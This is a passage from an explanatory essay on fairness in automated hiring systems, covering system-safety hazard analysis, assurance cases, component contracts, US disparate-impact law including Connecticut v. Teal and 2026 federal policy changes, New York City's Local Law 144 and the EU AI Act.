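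The vendor's cooperation determines how much an auditor can explain. TalentClue did not disclose its matching method or any fairness tests to Barcelona Activa or the audit team. pymetrics provided its records under an agreement that prevented it from editing or vetoing the research, and reran its models for the simulation. Global Witness bought advertisements without Meta's cooperation and looked at who saw them. This established a large difference, but an outsider can't determine with this method how much of it comes from prices, clicks or the available audience.

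Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies make access to documentation, test results and operational data a condition of buying a system. She also recommends recording analysts' search terms and monitoring results continuously, so that the next auditor can trace a change in the shortlists to the stage where it began.

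## Starting from the whole: system safety, hazard analysis and contracts between components

An auditor can trace a gap back through the stages only after the process has turned people away. Engineers who design aircraft or chemical plants can't wait for an accident, so they start from the harm they want to prevent and work out what each part must do. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed one of the best-known methods of this kind. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that safety is an emergent property, and that nobody can judge whether a valve is safe without knowing about the plant around it.

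Her argument draws on accidents in which every component worked as specified. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most probably because the landing legs produced brief false signals when they unfolded. These signals were normal, but the software, following its specification, treated them as a sign of touchdown and shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air. Nobody had allowed for this interaction. Leveson concludes that reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system. Likewise, fair components are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair system.

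Leveson uses "emergent" roughly as Wimsatt does. In this sense, engineers can secure an emergent property such as safety by constraining how the components interact, and the word doesn't imply that the property appears by itself.

### From losses to constraints

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis begins with losses, the outcomes that the people involved want to avoid. In hiring, one loss is that a capable person misses out on a job because of her sex, race or age. Another is that the employer hires weaker staff than it could have.

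The next step is to identify hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if other conditions are unfavourable. An employer can control whether equally capable women and men have similar chances of an offer, though not how many women study engineering. Three hazards would be that these chances differ widely, that capable people never learn of the vacancy, and that nobody can find out where in the process an applicant was lost. Negating each hazard gives a requirement on the whole system, for example that capable women and capable men each receive offers at no less than 0.8 times the other group's rate.

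The analysts then draw the control structure, which shows who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. In the hiring example, recruiters set the advertising budget and the CV model's cut-off score, and managers decide whom to hire. The recruiters need to know who saw the advertisement, who passed each stage and who got an offer. Leveson attributes many accidents to a controller, human or automatic, that acts on an inaccurate model of the process. Barcelona Activa sent out shortlists without systematically collecting employers' decisions. Drawing the control structure would have shown that this feedback was missing before anyone had measured a gap.

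With the drawing in hand, the analysts ask how each instruction or decision could create a hazard. Leveson distinguishes four ways, and each example leads to a constraint on some part of the process:

| | Unsafe action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone fails to act** | Recruiters leave the campaign unchanged although nine in ten viewers are men | The platform must report views by sex, and recruiters must change the campaign when the gap exceeds a limit |
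| **Someone acts when it does harm** | Recruiters raise the cut-off to save on interviews, and this excludes more capable women than capable men | Recruiters must compare the effect on both groups before they change the cut-off |
| **Someone acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order** | Managers see the CV model's score before they form their own view | The software must hide the score until the manager has recorded an assessment |
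| **Someone stops too soon or continues too long** | Recruiters close the vacancy after 100 applications, mostly from friends of current staff | The vacancy must stay open for a fixed period |

Finally, the analysts look for reasons why an unsafe action might occur, such as a platform that reports only the total number of views.

Most of these constraints do not resemble fairness measures. A fairness test of the CV model would not show whether managers saw its score too early. Yet one person can check the constraint on the software without examining the rest of the process. Leveson's method therefore starts by analysing the whole system to determine what to check in the parts.

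The method doesn't attach numbers to the constraints. This matters more for fairness than for many physical hazards that either happen or don't, such as a vessel bursting, because fairness comes in degrees and small gaps multiply across stages. An employer would therefore have to add a numerical limit for each stage.

### Hazard analysis in two recruitment departments

Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, tried a related method on real recruitment. They adapted an older technique, Preliminary Hazard Analysis, which lists what could go wrong in a design and rates each item. Their version has four steps:

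1. Draw the process, including its people, software and decisions.
2. Go through the drawing and ask where and how someone could suffer unfair treatment.
3. For each hazard, record the consequences and the first later decision it would affect, then rate its impact and likelihood.
4. Propose a change that would prevent, detect or compensate for the unfairness.

A table converts the two ratings into a level of risk. For example, a hazard with a moderate impact that occurs regularly has a medium-high risk. If the organisation treats people differently on purpose and can justify it, the analysts rate the impact as "none" but still record the reason.

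The researchers first applied the method to an invented process in which an AI tool ranks applicants and a recruiter decides whom to interview. They found eight hazards, including too much trust in the ranking. Twelve academics who discussed the exercise found the method clear but thought the ratings needed better guidance.

The later study covered two employers. Organisation A is an international manufacturer with about 2,000 staff, and Organisation B is a new school of a Swiss university with about 150. One director at A and two human resources staff at B described how they hire. The researchers drew a diagram of each process and corrected it with the help of these staff. Two researchers then marked hazards on separate printed copies, compared their findings and presented the combined list to the same staff.

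| | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| **Activities and decision points** | 45 | 70 |
| **Hazards** | 15 | 14 |
| **Found by both analysts** | 7 | 6 |
| **Found by only one analyst** | 8 | 8 |
| **Hazards that involve AI** | 1 | 3 |

Only 4 of the 29 hazards involve AI. One is that B uses a language model to write interview questions, which could favour candidates who practised with the same model. The other 25 include internal candidates who get a job without being compared with outsiders, tired reviewers, and senior committee members who dominate the discussion. Certifying the AI tools would therefore have left most of the hazards in place. People read the applications in both organisations, so AI would probably account for a larger share of the hazards at an employer that uses it to rank applicants.

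The overlap between the analysts gives a rough idea of how many hazards both missed. Ecologists make the same calculation with animals that they catch, mark and catch again. At A, one analyst found 9 hazards and the other 13, with 7 in common. At B, they found 9 and 11, with 6 in common. The estimated totals are

A: 9 × 13 / 7 ≈ 16.7

B: 9 × 11 / 6 = 16.5

so each list probably lacks at least two hazards. The true number may be higher, because the calculation assumes that all hazards are equally easy to notice. The staff at B did name one that both analysts had missed, concerning informal cases in the "messy world around these processes".

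The staff also corrected the researchers' claim that nobody at B was responsible for overseeing the whole process. One of the managers answered that, for professorships, "I'm in charge for the whole process." At A, the director agreed that the layout of a CV could influence reviewers but rejected a standard application form as too impersonal.

This is good evidence that the method can bring neglected problems to an employer's attention, but nobody has yet put the proposed changes into practice and measured whether they make hiring fairer. No applicants took part, and the analyst who applied the method had also led its development. Broccia and colleagues didn't test whether the risk ratings were reliable. The method also rates each hazard separately, so it doesn't add up small disadvantages that the same applicant meets at several stages.

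### From a claim to its evidence

A list of hazards and remedies is not yet an argument that a system is fair. In industries such as aviation, developers write a safety case, a structured argument that leads from the claim that a system is safe, through more specific claims, to the evidence for each. The general name is an assurance case. Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024), in *Fair by design*, illustrate one for fairness, using a tool that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes are at high risk of developing hypertension. Part of such a case could run as follows:

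- **Main claim:** The tool is fair.
  - **Claim:** It doesn't discriminate against marginalized groups of patients. **Evidence:** its error rates for each group.
  - **Claim:** Patients and clinicians helped to design it. **Evidence:** records of the meetings.
  - **Claim:** It doesn't put an unfair burden on clinicians. **Evidence:** training records, and written rules on who is responsible when a clinician disagrees with the tool.

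Kaas and colleagues want claims about all twelve stages of a project, from planning to withdrawal. They don't complete the case, but they describe the decisions it would have to justify. The tool's developers selected 42,000 of 476,000 patient records, kept the 20 variables that clinics recorded most often, filled gaps with average values, and evaluated the result with the default measures in their software.

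Each choice could be harmless or harmful. Suppose one group of patients has an average body mass index of 31, compared with 28 overall, and clinics record it less often for this group. Filling the gaps with 28 would make these patients look healthier than they are, and the tool may underestimate their risk. A single accuracy figure for all patients wouldn't reveal the error, but someone who has to support the claim about marginalized groups would need to look for it.

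The weak point of an assurance case is the step from the specific claims to the main one. True specific claims make the main claim reasonable but don't guarantee it, as true premises would in a proof. For example, a case that a hiring process is fair would need a claim about how the CV model and the interview combine, with evidence to support it, even if each step is fair in isolation.

*The why and how of trustworthy AI*, by Schmitz, Akila and colleagues, divides the work into a top-down phase and a bottom-up phase. For a credit-scoring system, the top-down phase would identify discrimination as a risk and set criteria for it, such as a target for demographic parity. In the bottom-up phase, developers choose measures for the data, the model, the surrounding software and the daily operation, then argue that together these meet the criteria. Schmitz and colleagues note that researchers have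 proposed over 20 fairness metrics, but no official body has specified which to use for a given purpose. They also write that quality "cannot be broken down" within a complex model, because its inner parts are hard to interpret. That is a reason not to assess a neural network layer by layer, but it doesn't rule out separate checks on the stages of a hiring process.

Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, try to express such a hierarchy in numbers. They draw a graph that connects each requirement, such as transparency, to its aspects, such as traceability and explainability, and connects each aspect to the components that affect it. The arrows can point down towards the components or up towards the requirements. They then apply PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages by their incoming links, and TrustRank, a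 variant in which people first choose some items to trust. The TrustRank score of an item p is

TR(p) = (1 − α) × S(p) + α × Σ TR(q) / L(q)

Here S(p) is 1 if people trust p from the start and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every item q with an arrow to p, and L(q) is the number of arrows leaving q. The constant α, often 0.85, sets how much of the score comes through the arrows. The algorithm rescales the scores so that they add up to 1.

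The scores depend heavily on the analyst's choices. In a hypothetical example with arrows pointing up, traceability scores 0.48 and explainability 0.26 if the analyst trusts the aspects of transparency from the start. If the analyst trusts three particular components instead, traceability scores 0.11 and explainability 0.27, which reverses their order although the system is the same. Since the scores always add up to 1, they can't show that a system as a whole has become more trustworthy.

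A more basic problem is that the formula doesn't use measurements of any component. An employer could replace a fair CV model with a biased one, and every score would stay the same unless someone changed the graph or the list of trusted items. Papademas and colleagues acknowledge that connections alone can't capture trustworthiness. The scores could still help an auditor decide what to examine first, because PageRank gives high scores to items that many others depend on.

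### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* that developers too often look for safety in the model itself. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal uses an email to lure the reader to a harmful web page. The email may contain only an ordinary message about a deadline and a link. The language model that writes it has no access to the page and can't distinguish a criminal from an office worker, so developers could only prevent it from writing phishing emails by making it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email filters and web browsers.

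The argument carries over to fairness, since a CV model has no data on the other steps of the hiring process.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues had made a similar case about fairness in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). Computer scientists usually draw a boundary around the data and the model and leave out the social setting. Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap. A tool that predicts reoffending may have equal error rates for two groups, but its effect depends on whether judges follow its advice equally often for both. They also warn that a tool may not suit a new setting, and that people may change their behaviour in response to it. For example, recruiters may stop reading the CVs of low-scoring applicants, even if the employer meant the scores only as advice.

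Facebook researchers Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) reached a compatible view in *Fairness On The Ground*, writing that individual models "may be the wrong level" at which to impose substantive fairness requirements. They cite lending research which found that equalizing false negative rates between racial groups would, in some situations, lower the credit scores of some African American borrowers. This can happen, for example, when the lender approves more people who then fail to repay.

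But Bakalar and colleagues also describe successful repairs to single models. IBM's software for recognizing gender in photographs often misclassified dark-skinned women. After IBM trained a new version on more representative images, the error rate for these women reportedly fell almost tenfold. Researchers at Jigsaw, a Google unit, found that their model for detecting abusive comments flagged harmless sentences containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Adding neutral sentences with these words to the training data improved the model.

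Errors like these carry over to every product that uses the model. A website that hides abusive comments and a school that reports them would both treat harmless comments about gay people as abuse, and one repair to the model would help both. In retrieval experiments by Kim and colleagues, each system's gender bias likewise stayed close to its language model's. The case for repairing the model itself is even stronger when anyone can download it, because whoever runs a copy can leave out the developer's filters.

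Suppliers also control only their own part. A company that sells a CV model can't inspect every customer's interviews, so if fairness belonged only to whole systems, the company could test or promise little. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where harm depends on facts the model can't observe, such as a criminal's plans, and weaker where the model makes the same mistake almost everywhere.

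Even if software recognizes gender in photographs equally well for everyone, people can object to using it at all, and repairing the model won't resolve that objection. Bakalar and colleagues treat accuracy as a question of implementation, and the software's purpose and the rules for its use as questions of product and policy.

### Contracts between components

A supplier can promise something useful without knowing the whole system if it states the conditions under which the promise holds. Software engineers call this a contract. A component with a contract guarantees a property of its outputs, provided that its inputs meet certain assumptions. If the first component's guarantee implies the second component's assumption, the guarantees carry through to the end:

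if ⟨A₁⟩ M₁ ⟨G₁⟩ and ⟨A₂⟩ M₂ ⟨G₂⟩, and G₁ implies A₂, then ⟨A₁⟩ M₁ followed by M₂ ⟨G₂⟩

Here ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ means that component M guarantees G whenever its inputs satisfy A.

Suppose an employer requires that neither sex should receive offers at less than 0.8 times the other's rate. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that everyone who passes the interview gets an offer. The interviewers pass 60% of strong candidates and 20% of weaker ones, regardless of sex. The employer could use these contracts:

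| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| **CV model** | The applicants resemble those in its test data | The lower forwarding rate is at least 0.9 times the higher, and 40% to 50% of the people forwarded from each group are strong candidates |
| **Interview** | 40% to 50% of the people who arrive from each group are strong candidates | The lower pass rate is at least 0.9 times the higher |

The worst case for the interview is that 40% of one group and 50% of the other are strong:

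(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9

The ratio for the whole process is then at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which meets the requirement.

The employer works from the top down when it divides 0.8 between the two steps, and the teams then work from the bottom up by checking their own steps and combining the results. A vendor can test its part before the customer has assembled the rest, because the contract describes the people for whom the test result has to hold. The employer can also replace the CV model without retesting the interview, as long as the new model guarantees at least as much as the old one without assuming more.

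Contracts also help to locate a fault. Suppose far fewer women than men apply, and the employer adopts the rule that Parasurama and Ipeirotis simulated, with equal numbers of women and men on the shortlist. As a result, only 20% of the women on the shortlist are strong candidates, compared with 50% of the men. The interviewers pass 28% of the women and 40% of the men, a ratio of 0.7. They haven't broken their contract, because its assumption no longer holds, so the employer has to look at the new shortlist rule.

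The example works because the interviewers respond only to whether a candidate is strong. A learned component may respond to anything in its input. Suppose a model that scores video interviews replaces the interviewers and passes only 30% of strong candidates who have had a career break. Half of the women and half of the men forwarded to it are strong, as the contract allows. If half of the strong women and none of the strong men have had a career break, the model passes 32.5% of the women and 40% of the men. The ratio is 0.81 instead of 0.9, so the guarantee fails even though the assumption holds. The assumption should have mentioned career breaks, but nobody can list everything that might affect a learned model's decisions.

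Testing can't fully make up for an incomplete list. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, compares learned components with ordinary programs, for which engineers can prove some properties and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Neural networks have no comparable measure, because tests can activate every part of a network without covering every situation that matters. Success in hard cases also doesn't guarantee success in easier ones. In simulations, driving systems that handled a difficult situation sometimes failed when testers made it simpler.

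The same difficulty affects an assumption about which candidates reach a stage of hiring, though Sifakis doesn't discuss hiring. A scoring model may treat women and men alike on a varied test group and still favour men on a particular shortlist. When the inputs are texts or videos, someone has to judge whether they meet the assumption, because no instrument measures whether a candidate is strong.

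An employer can reduce this risk by monitoring the assumption. It can compare each month's shortlists with the test data and suspend the guarantee when they differ too much. This would catch a rise in the number of applicants with career breaks, if the employer records those breaks, but it wouldn't catch a change in a feature that nobody had thought of. A contract for a learned component is therefore closer to a well-supported prediction than to a proof.

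### Objections to starting from the whole

One objection to starting from the whole system is that nobody can say where that system ends. A hiring process depends on schools, on other employers and on who can afford to live nearby. The staff at Organisation B found a hazard outside their diagram of the process, so even a careful analysis can set the system's boundary in the wrong place.

Leveson's usual advice is to include what the designers can control. This excludes schools, but an employer shouldn't use it to exclude an advertising platform. The employer can't change the platform's algorithm, but it can ask for figures on who saw the advertisement, or advertise elsewhere. The boundary also depends on who is doing the analysis. No single lender controls whether three lenders all refuse the same women, whereas a regulator can influence all three and has reason to treat them as one system.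 The objection shows that analysts have to state and defend their boundary. An audit of a single model also has a boundary, and it is often much harder to defend.

A more practical worry is that if fairness is a property of the whole system, every supplier can blame the way the parts were combined, and nobody has to answer for unfair results. The blame may then fall on whoever is closest to the decision. Kaas and colleagues warn that a clinician who works with an AI tool can become a "liability sink", held responsible for failures of the entire system.

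Top-down methods can prevent this by assigning each duty to someone. Bakalar and colleagues would refer a flaw in a model to its engineers, an unfair rule to the people who set policy, and an unfair purpose to the product's leaders. Schmitz and colleagues want organisations to assign responsibility for the remaining risks to particular roles. Sifakis argues that responsibility must stay with the people and organisations that develop and operate a system, because punishing a machine is meaningless.

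Even if every team keeps its contract, the whole system can fail because whoever divided up the requirement made a mistake. Someone therefore has to be responsible for the division. In a hiring process, that is most naturally the employer, who chooses the components and makes the offers, although the law may divide duties along the supply chain differently. At Organisation B, the manager in charge of professorships could take this responsibility, because an appointment can't go ahead without the required signatures.

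The last objection is that a whole system can be measured only late, when changes are expensive and people may already have suffered. Analysis can start earlier. Broccia and colleagues' method needs only a drawing of the process, and Kaas and colleagues begin before anyone has collected data. Sifakis describes a fleet of driverless taxis that blocked a junction for hours, although each car was following its own programmed logic. He argues that designers have to look for such interactions at the design stage, because they are difficult to analyse afterwards.

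Analysis can't replace measurement, but measuring the final result takes time. Suppose equal numbers of women and men apply to an employer that makes two offers per vacancy. If women receive offers at 0.8 times the men's rate, they get about 44% of the offers instead of half. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a standard statistical test, the employer needs about 630 offers, or more than 300 vacancies. Until then, it has to rely on data from the earlier stages, where the numbers are larger, and on an argument about how those stages affect offers.

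## What the law tests: the step, the tool or the outcome

Rejected applicants who sue an employer have to say whether the unfairness lies in the final list of hires, in one step of the selection, or in the software used at that step. US courts dealt with this question long before companies sold CV models. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), courts have applied it not only to deliberate discrimination but also to disparate impact (or adverse impact), in which an apparently neutral practice excludes one group more than others. Such a practice is unlawful unless the employer can justify it by the needs of the job.

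### A balanced result and an unequal test

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the group that had done worse at the first step did better in the final result. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of Connecticut's welfare department had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To keep the post they had to pass a written exam, and all four failed. The state later promoted 46 of those who passed, considering their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. According to the appeals court, the state also used an affirmative-action programme to ensure a significant number of minority supervisors, though the state disputed that description.

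| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate / white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed the exam** | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| **Promoted, among those who passed** | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| **Promoted, among all candidates** | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The state's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that one component of the process had an adverse impact on Black candidates but the process as a whole did not, and argued that the final result was a complete defence. The Court rejected that argument by five votes to four.

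Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, relied on the wording of Title VII, which prohibits practices that tend to deprive "any individual of employment opportunities". The four employees lost their opportunity when they failed the exam, whatever happened to the people who passed. In a case of open discrimination, an employer that refuses a woman a job because of her sex can't defend itself by saying it hired other women. Brennan saw no reason to accept that defense when the barrier is a neutral test that excludes one group more than another.

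The majority did not find the exam unlawful. Connecticut could still defend it by showing that it measured skills a supervisor needs.

The moral argument for testing each step is strong. A person who fails the first step never reaches the second, even if their group's promotion rate recovers later. Teal gained nothing from the promotion of eleven other Black candidates. Similarly, if a CV model wrongly rejects capable women, an employer who favours the women who get past it does nothing for those it rejected.

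This argument also applies to the 53 white candidates who failed. If the exam had nothing to do with the job, they too lost their chance for no good reason. Four white employees joined the lawsuit, but under a Connecticut law that required promotion exams to be job-related. The Black employees had a claim under Title VII because the exam disproportionately excluded their group. So more people could object that an irrelevant exam had held them back than could bring a Title VII claim on that basis.

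Justice Powell argued in dissent that the majority had confused the purpose of Title VII with its methods of proof. Title VII aims to protect individuals, but a disparate-impact case proves discrimination through group figures. Nobody had shown that the exam misjudged Teal in particular. If she could rely on her group's pass rate, he thought, the state had to be allowed to cite her group's promotion rate in its defense.

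Powell was right that the ratio of 0.68 describes a group, not Teal's ability. But the promotion rate doesn't rebut that ratio, because the exam still excluded Black candidates more often. The later figures show only that the state then favoured the Black candidates who passed. Powell's reply works only if the law protects a group's share of the jobs rather than each person's chance to compete for them.

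The dissent makes a more damaging point in a footnote, that Connecticut could have combined the exam score with everything else it knew about each candidate and made a single decision. Even on the majority's reasoning, only the final promotions would then have counted. If the state had promoted Black candidates at the same rate as white candidates, it would have promoted six or seven Black candidates instead of eleven and faced no liability for disparate impact.

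The legal status of a component can therefore depend on how an employer arranges the process. A CV model that rejects everyone below a cut-off is a barrier like the exam. If a manager instead weighs the same score alongside the CV, the score is one factor in a larger decision, even if she follows it nearly every time.

### Naming the practice

In 1989 the Supreme Court considered the reverse situation, an unequal result without an identified cause. At an Alaskan salmon company, most cannery workers were nonwhite and most people in other jobs were white. The Court held in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* that this imbalance wasn't enough to make a case, because the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused it. The Court feared that employers would otherwise adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits. Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to reverse another part of the ruling but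 kept this requirement.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the lawyers who advise the US executive branch, sets out the three steps of a claim:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
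3. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Title VII makes an exception to the first step. If the claimant can show that the elements of a decision-making process "are not capable of separation for analysis", a court may treat the whole process as one practice. The memorandum that Congress designated as the official history of the 1991 amendment gives the example of height and weight requirements that together serve as a test of strength.

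On this approach, a CV model that combines hundreds of features would probably count as one practice, since nobody could say what each feature contributed to a rejection. The model and the interview can be separated if the employer records who passed each. A claimant can then compare the groups at both steps and has to say which one caused the gap. Without those records, the claimant has a better argument for judging the whole process by its result.

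Because a claimant must name a practice, harm that is spread over several separable steps is hard to challenge. Three steps with a ratio of 0.8 each multiply to a final ratio of 0.51. The claimant can easily show that the overall result is unequal, but has only a borderline case against any single step. The exception for steps that can't be analysed separately doesn't apply.

The 1991 amendment also limits how an employer can fix a step. It forbids adjusting the scores of employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out some of the policies that in theory achieve stage-by-stage fairness with little loss, such as the different screening rules that Blum and colleagues use for each group.

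### The four-fifths rule and federal policy in late 2026

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally regard a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the rule has never been a legal definition of discrimination. One of the agencies, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces Title VII but can make binding rules under it only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. An employer can lose in court with a ratio of 0.85 if the gap is statistically significant, or win with a ratio of 0.75 if the practice is justified.

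The Guidelines apply the rule to the whole process first. If the overall result shows no adverse impact, the agencies will usually not act over a single component. If there is adverse impact, the employer has to look for the component responsible. In *Teal*, Connecticut asked the Court to defer to this policy, but the majority replied that the agencies had described only how they would use their own discretion. For decades, then, a rejected applicant has been able to sue over one step even when the overall result was balanced and the agencies would usually not act.

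Connecticut's promotions also show how crude the rule is. White candidates were promoted at 0.59 times the rate of Black candidates, so under the rule, the result the state offered as a defence would itself count as evidence of adverse impact against white candidates. With only 46 promotions, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, but the gap in exam results is much harder to explain that way.

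Since 2025 the federal government has been abandoning disparate impact. An executive order that year led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, dated 9 June 2026, concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. In its view, unequal results matter only as evidence that an employer probably discriminated on purpose. The Office also argues that employers who fear liability for the results alone will start choosing people by race. Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that this was itself racial discrimination.

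The opinion still focuses on the individual step but makes a claim much harder to win. Claimants must show that the practice itself caused the gap, rather than "external factors or other employer practices". The Office of Legal Counsel objects that the Guidelines make the employer search for the cause once the overall result is unequal. But the employer has the records of each step, while an applicant may not know which software scored her CV.

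Employers have to prove less under the opinion, which presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures are related to the job. The Justice Department summarizes this as letting employers use any practice that is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Under this standard, Connecticut would need to show only that a written exam was a reasonable way to choose supervisors.

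It could still be unlawful because of why the state chose its pass mark. The state set the mark at 65, below the average score of 70.4, apparently to reduce the exam's effect on Black candidates, who scored on average 6.7 points lower than white candidates. According to the opinion, even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

The worry about quotas has some force. Under *Teal*, a balanced total doesn't excuse an unequal test, so employers have one less reason to adjust the numbers at the end. But they also have a reason to even out the pass rates at every step. Finding out which effect is stronger would take data on how employers behave, and the opinion's argument rests on court cases and legal scholarship, without such data.

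OPM, the federal government's personnel office, followed by removing the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up cases based on disparate impact, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action* describes an EEOC enforcement plan that prioritizes cases of deliberate discrimination instead.

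These changes don't bind the courts. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that the opinion does not amend Title VII and that private and state-law claims remain available. As of late 2026, a rejected applicant can therefore still rely on *Teal* but is likely to get little help from federal agencies.

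The EEOC is close to rescinding the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review, though other agencies could continue to apply the Guidelines.

The EEOC also wants to stop collecting demographic data on companies' employees. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the sex, race and ethnicity of their staff in ten broad job categories. Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the commission voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending this requirement, arguing that the data are unnecessary for enforcement and a substantial burden. The reports cannot show which step of a hiring process is at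 fault, because they count employees and leave out rejected applicants. But they do reveal unequal workforces, which often lead to an investigation of the steps.

### New York City audits the tool

New York City's Local Law 144 instead requires a test of the tool. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates before using the tool.

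For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For the CV model that forwarded 30% of women and 40% of men, the summary would show a ratio of 0.75 for women and 0.59 for Black women. The figures for combinations would also reveal fairness gerrymandering by sex and race. But the audit doesn't cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a sample of 50,000 people, that could exclude a group of 999, which is large enough to detect a substantial gap.

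Many tools score people instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can miss a gap in who the employer selects. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If 15 of the 20 highest scorers are men and the employer interviews only those 20, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

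The city sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.59 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although the published figure may help someone who sues under another law.

The law defines the audit as a test of the tool's disparate impact, so it doesn't cover who saw the advertisement, how managers used the scores or who received an offer. A practical advantage is that one vendor can arrange an audit for many customers. The city's rules allow an auditor to pool historical data from several employers, or to use test data when there isn't enough history. An audit based on one employer's past applicants measures the tool as that employer used it, up to the time of the audit. An audit that pools employers' data can hide the kind of gap that Bommasani and colleagues found in single positions at pymetrics' clients, and one that uses test data has all the weaknesses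 of testing in isolation.

The rules also apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that tells its managers to treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that it doesn't need an audit. This resembles the loophole Powell described in 1982, because in both cases a score gets less scrutiny once someone combines it with other information.

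Reviews of compliance suggest that many employers have stayed outside the law's scope or ignored it. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting the other cases. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, and an outsider can't tell which.

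New York State's Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city agency responsible had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, three quarters of the calls never reached the right agency. Relying on complaints is poorly suited to this problem because applicants seldom know that a tool rejected them or that it treated other people differently.

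### The European Union divides the duties

The EU's AI Act divides duties among the companies that build and use an AI system. Suppose a vendor builds a CV-screening product on another company's language model and sells it to an employer.

The language model is general-purpose. Its provider must document how it trained and tested the model, including any methods it used to detect bias in the data, and give the vendor enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include large-scale harm to fundamental rights. None of these duties requires a test of how the model ranks job applicants in this product.

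The screening product is a high-risk AI system because the Act puts most software for recruiting and evaluating applicants in that category. The vendor, as its provider, must examine the training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the applicants customers will screen. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the product performs for specific groups.

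Unlike New York's law, the category expressly includes systems for placing targeted job advertisements. It is less clear whether the category covers a general advertising platform's delivery algorithm, because the classification depends on what the provider intends the system to be used for.

As the system's deployer, the employer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. The Act doesn't require the employer to compare the groups' chances of a job offer.

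Under Article 25, an employer takes on the vendor's duties if it puts its own name on the product or modifies it substantially. The same can happen if it sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, because this gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose that its provider never intended. The original provider must cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

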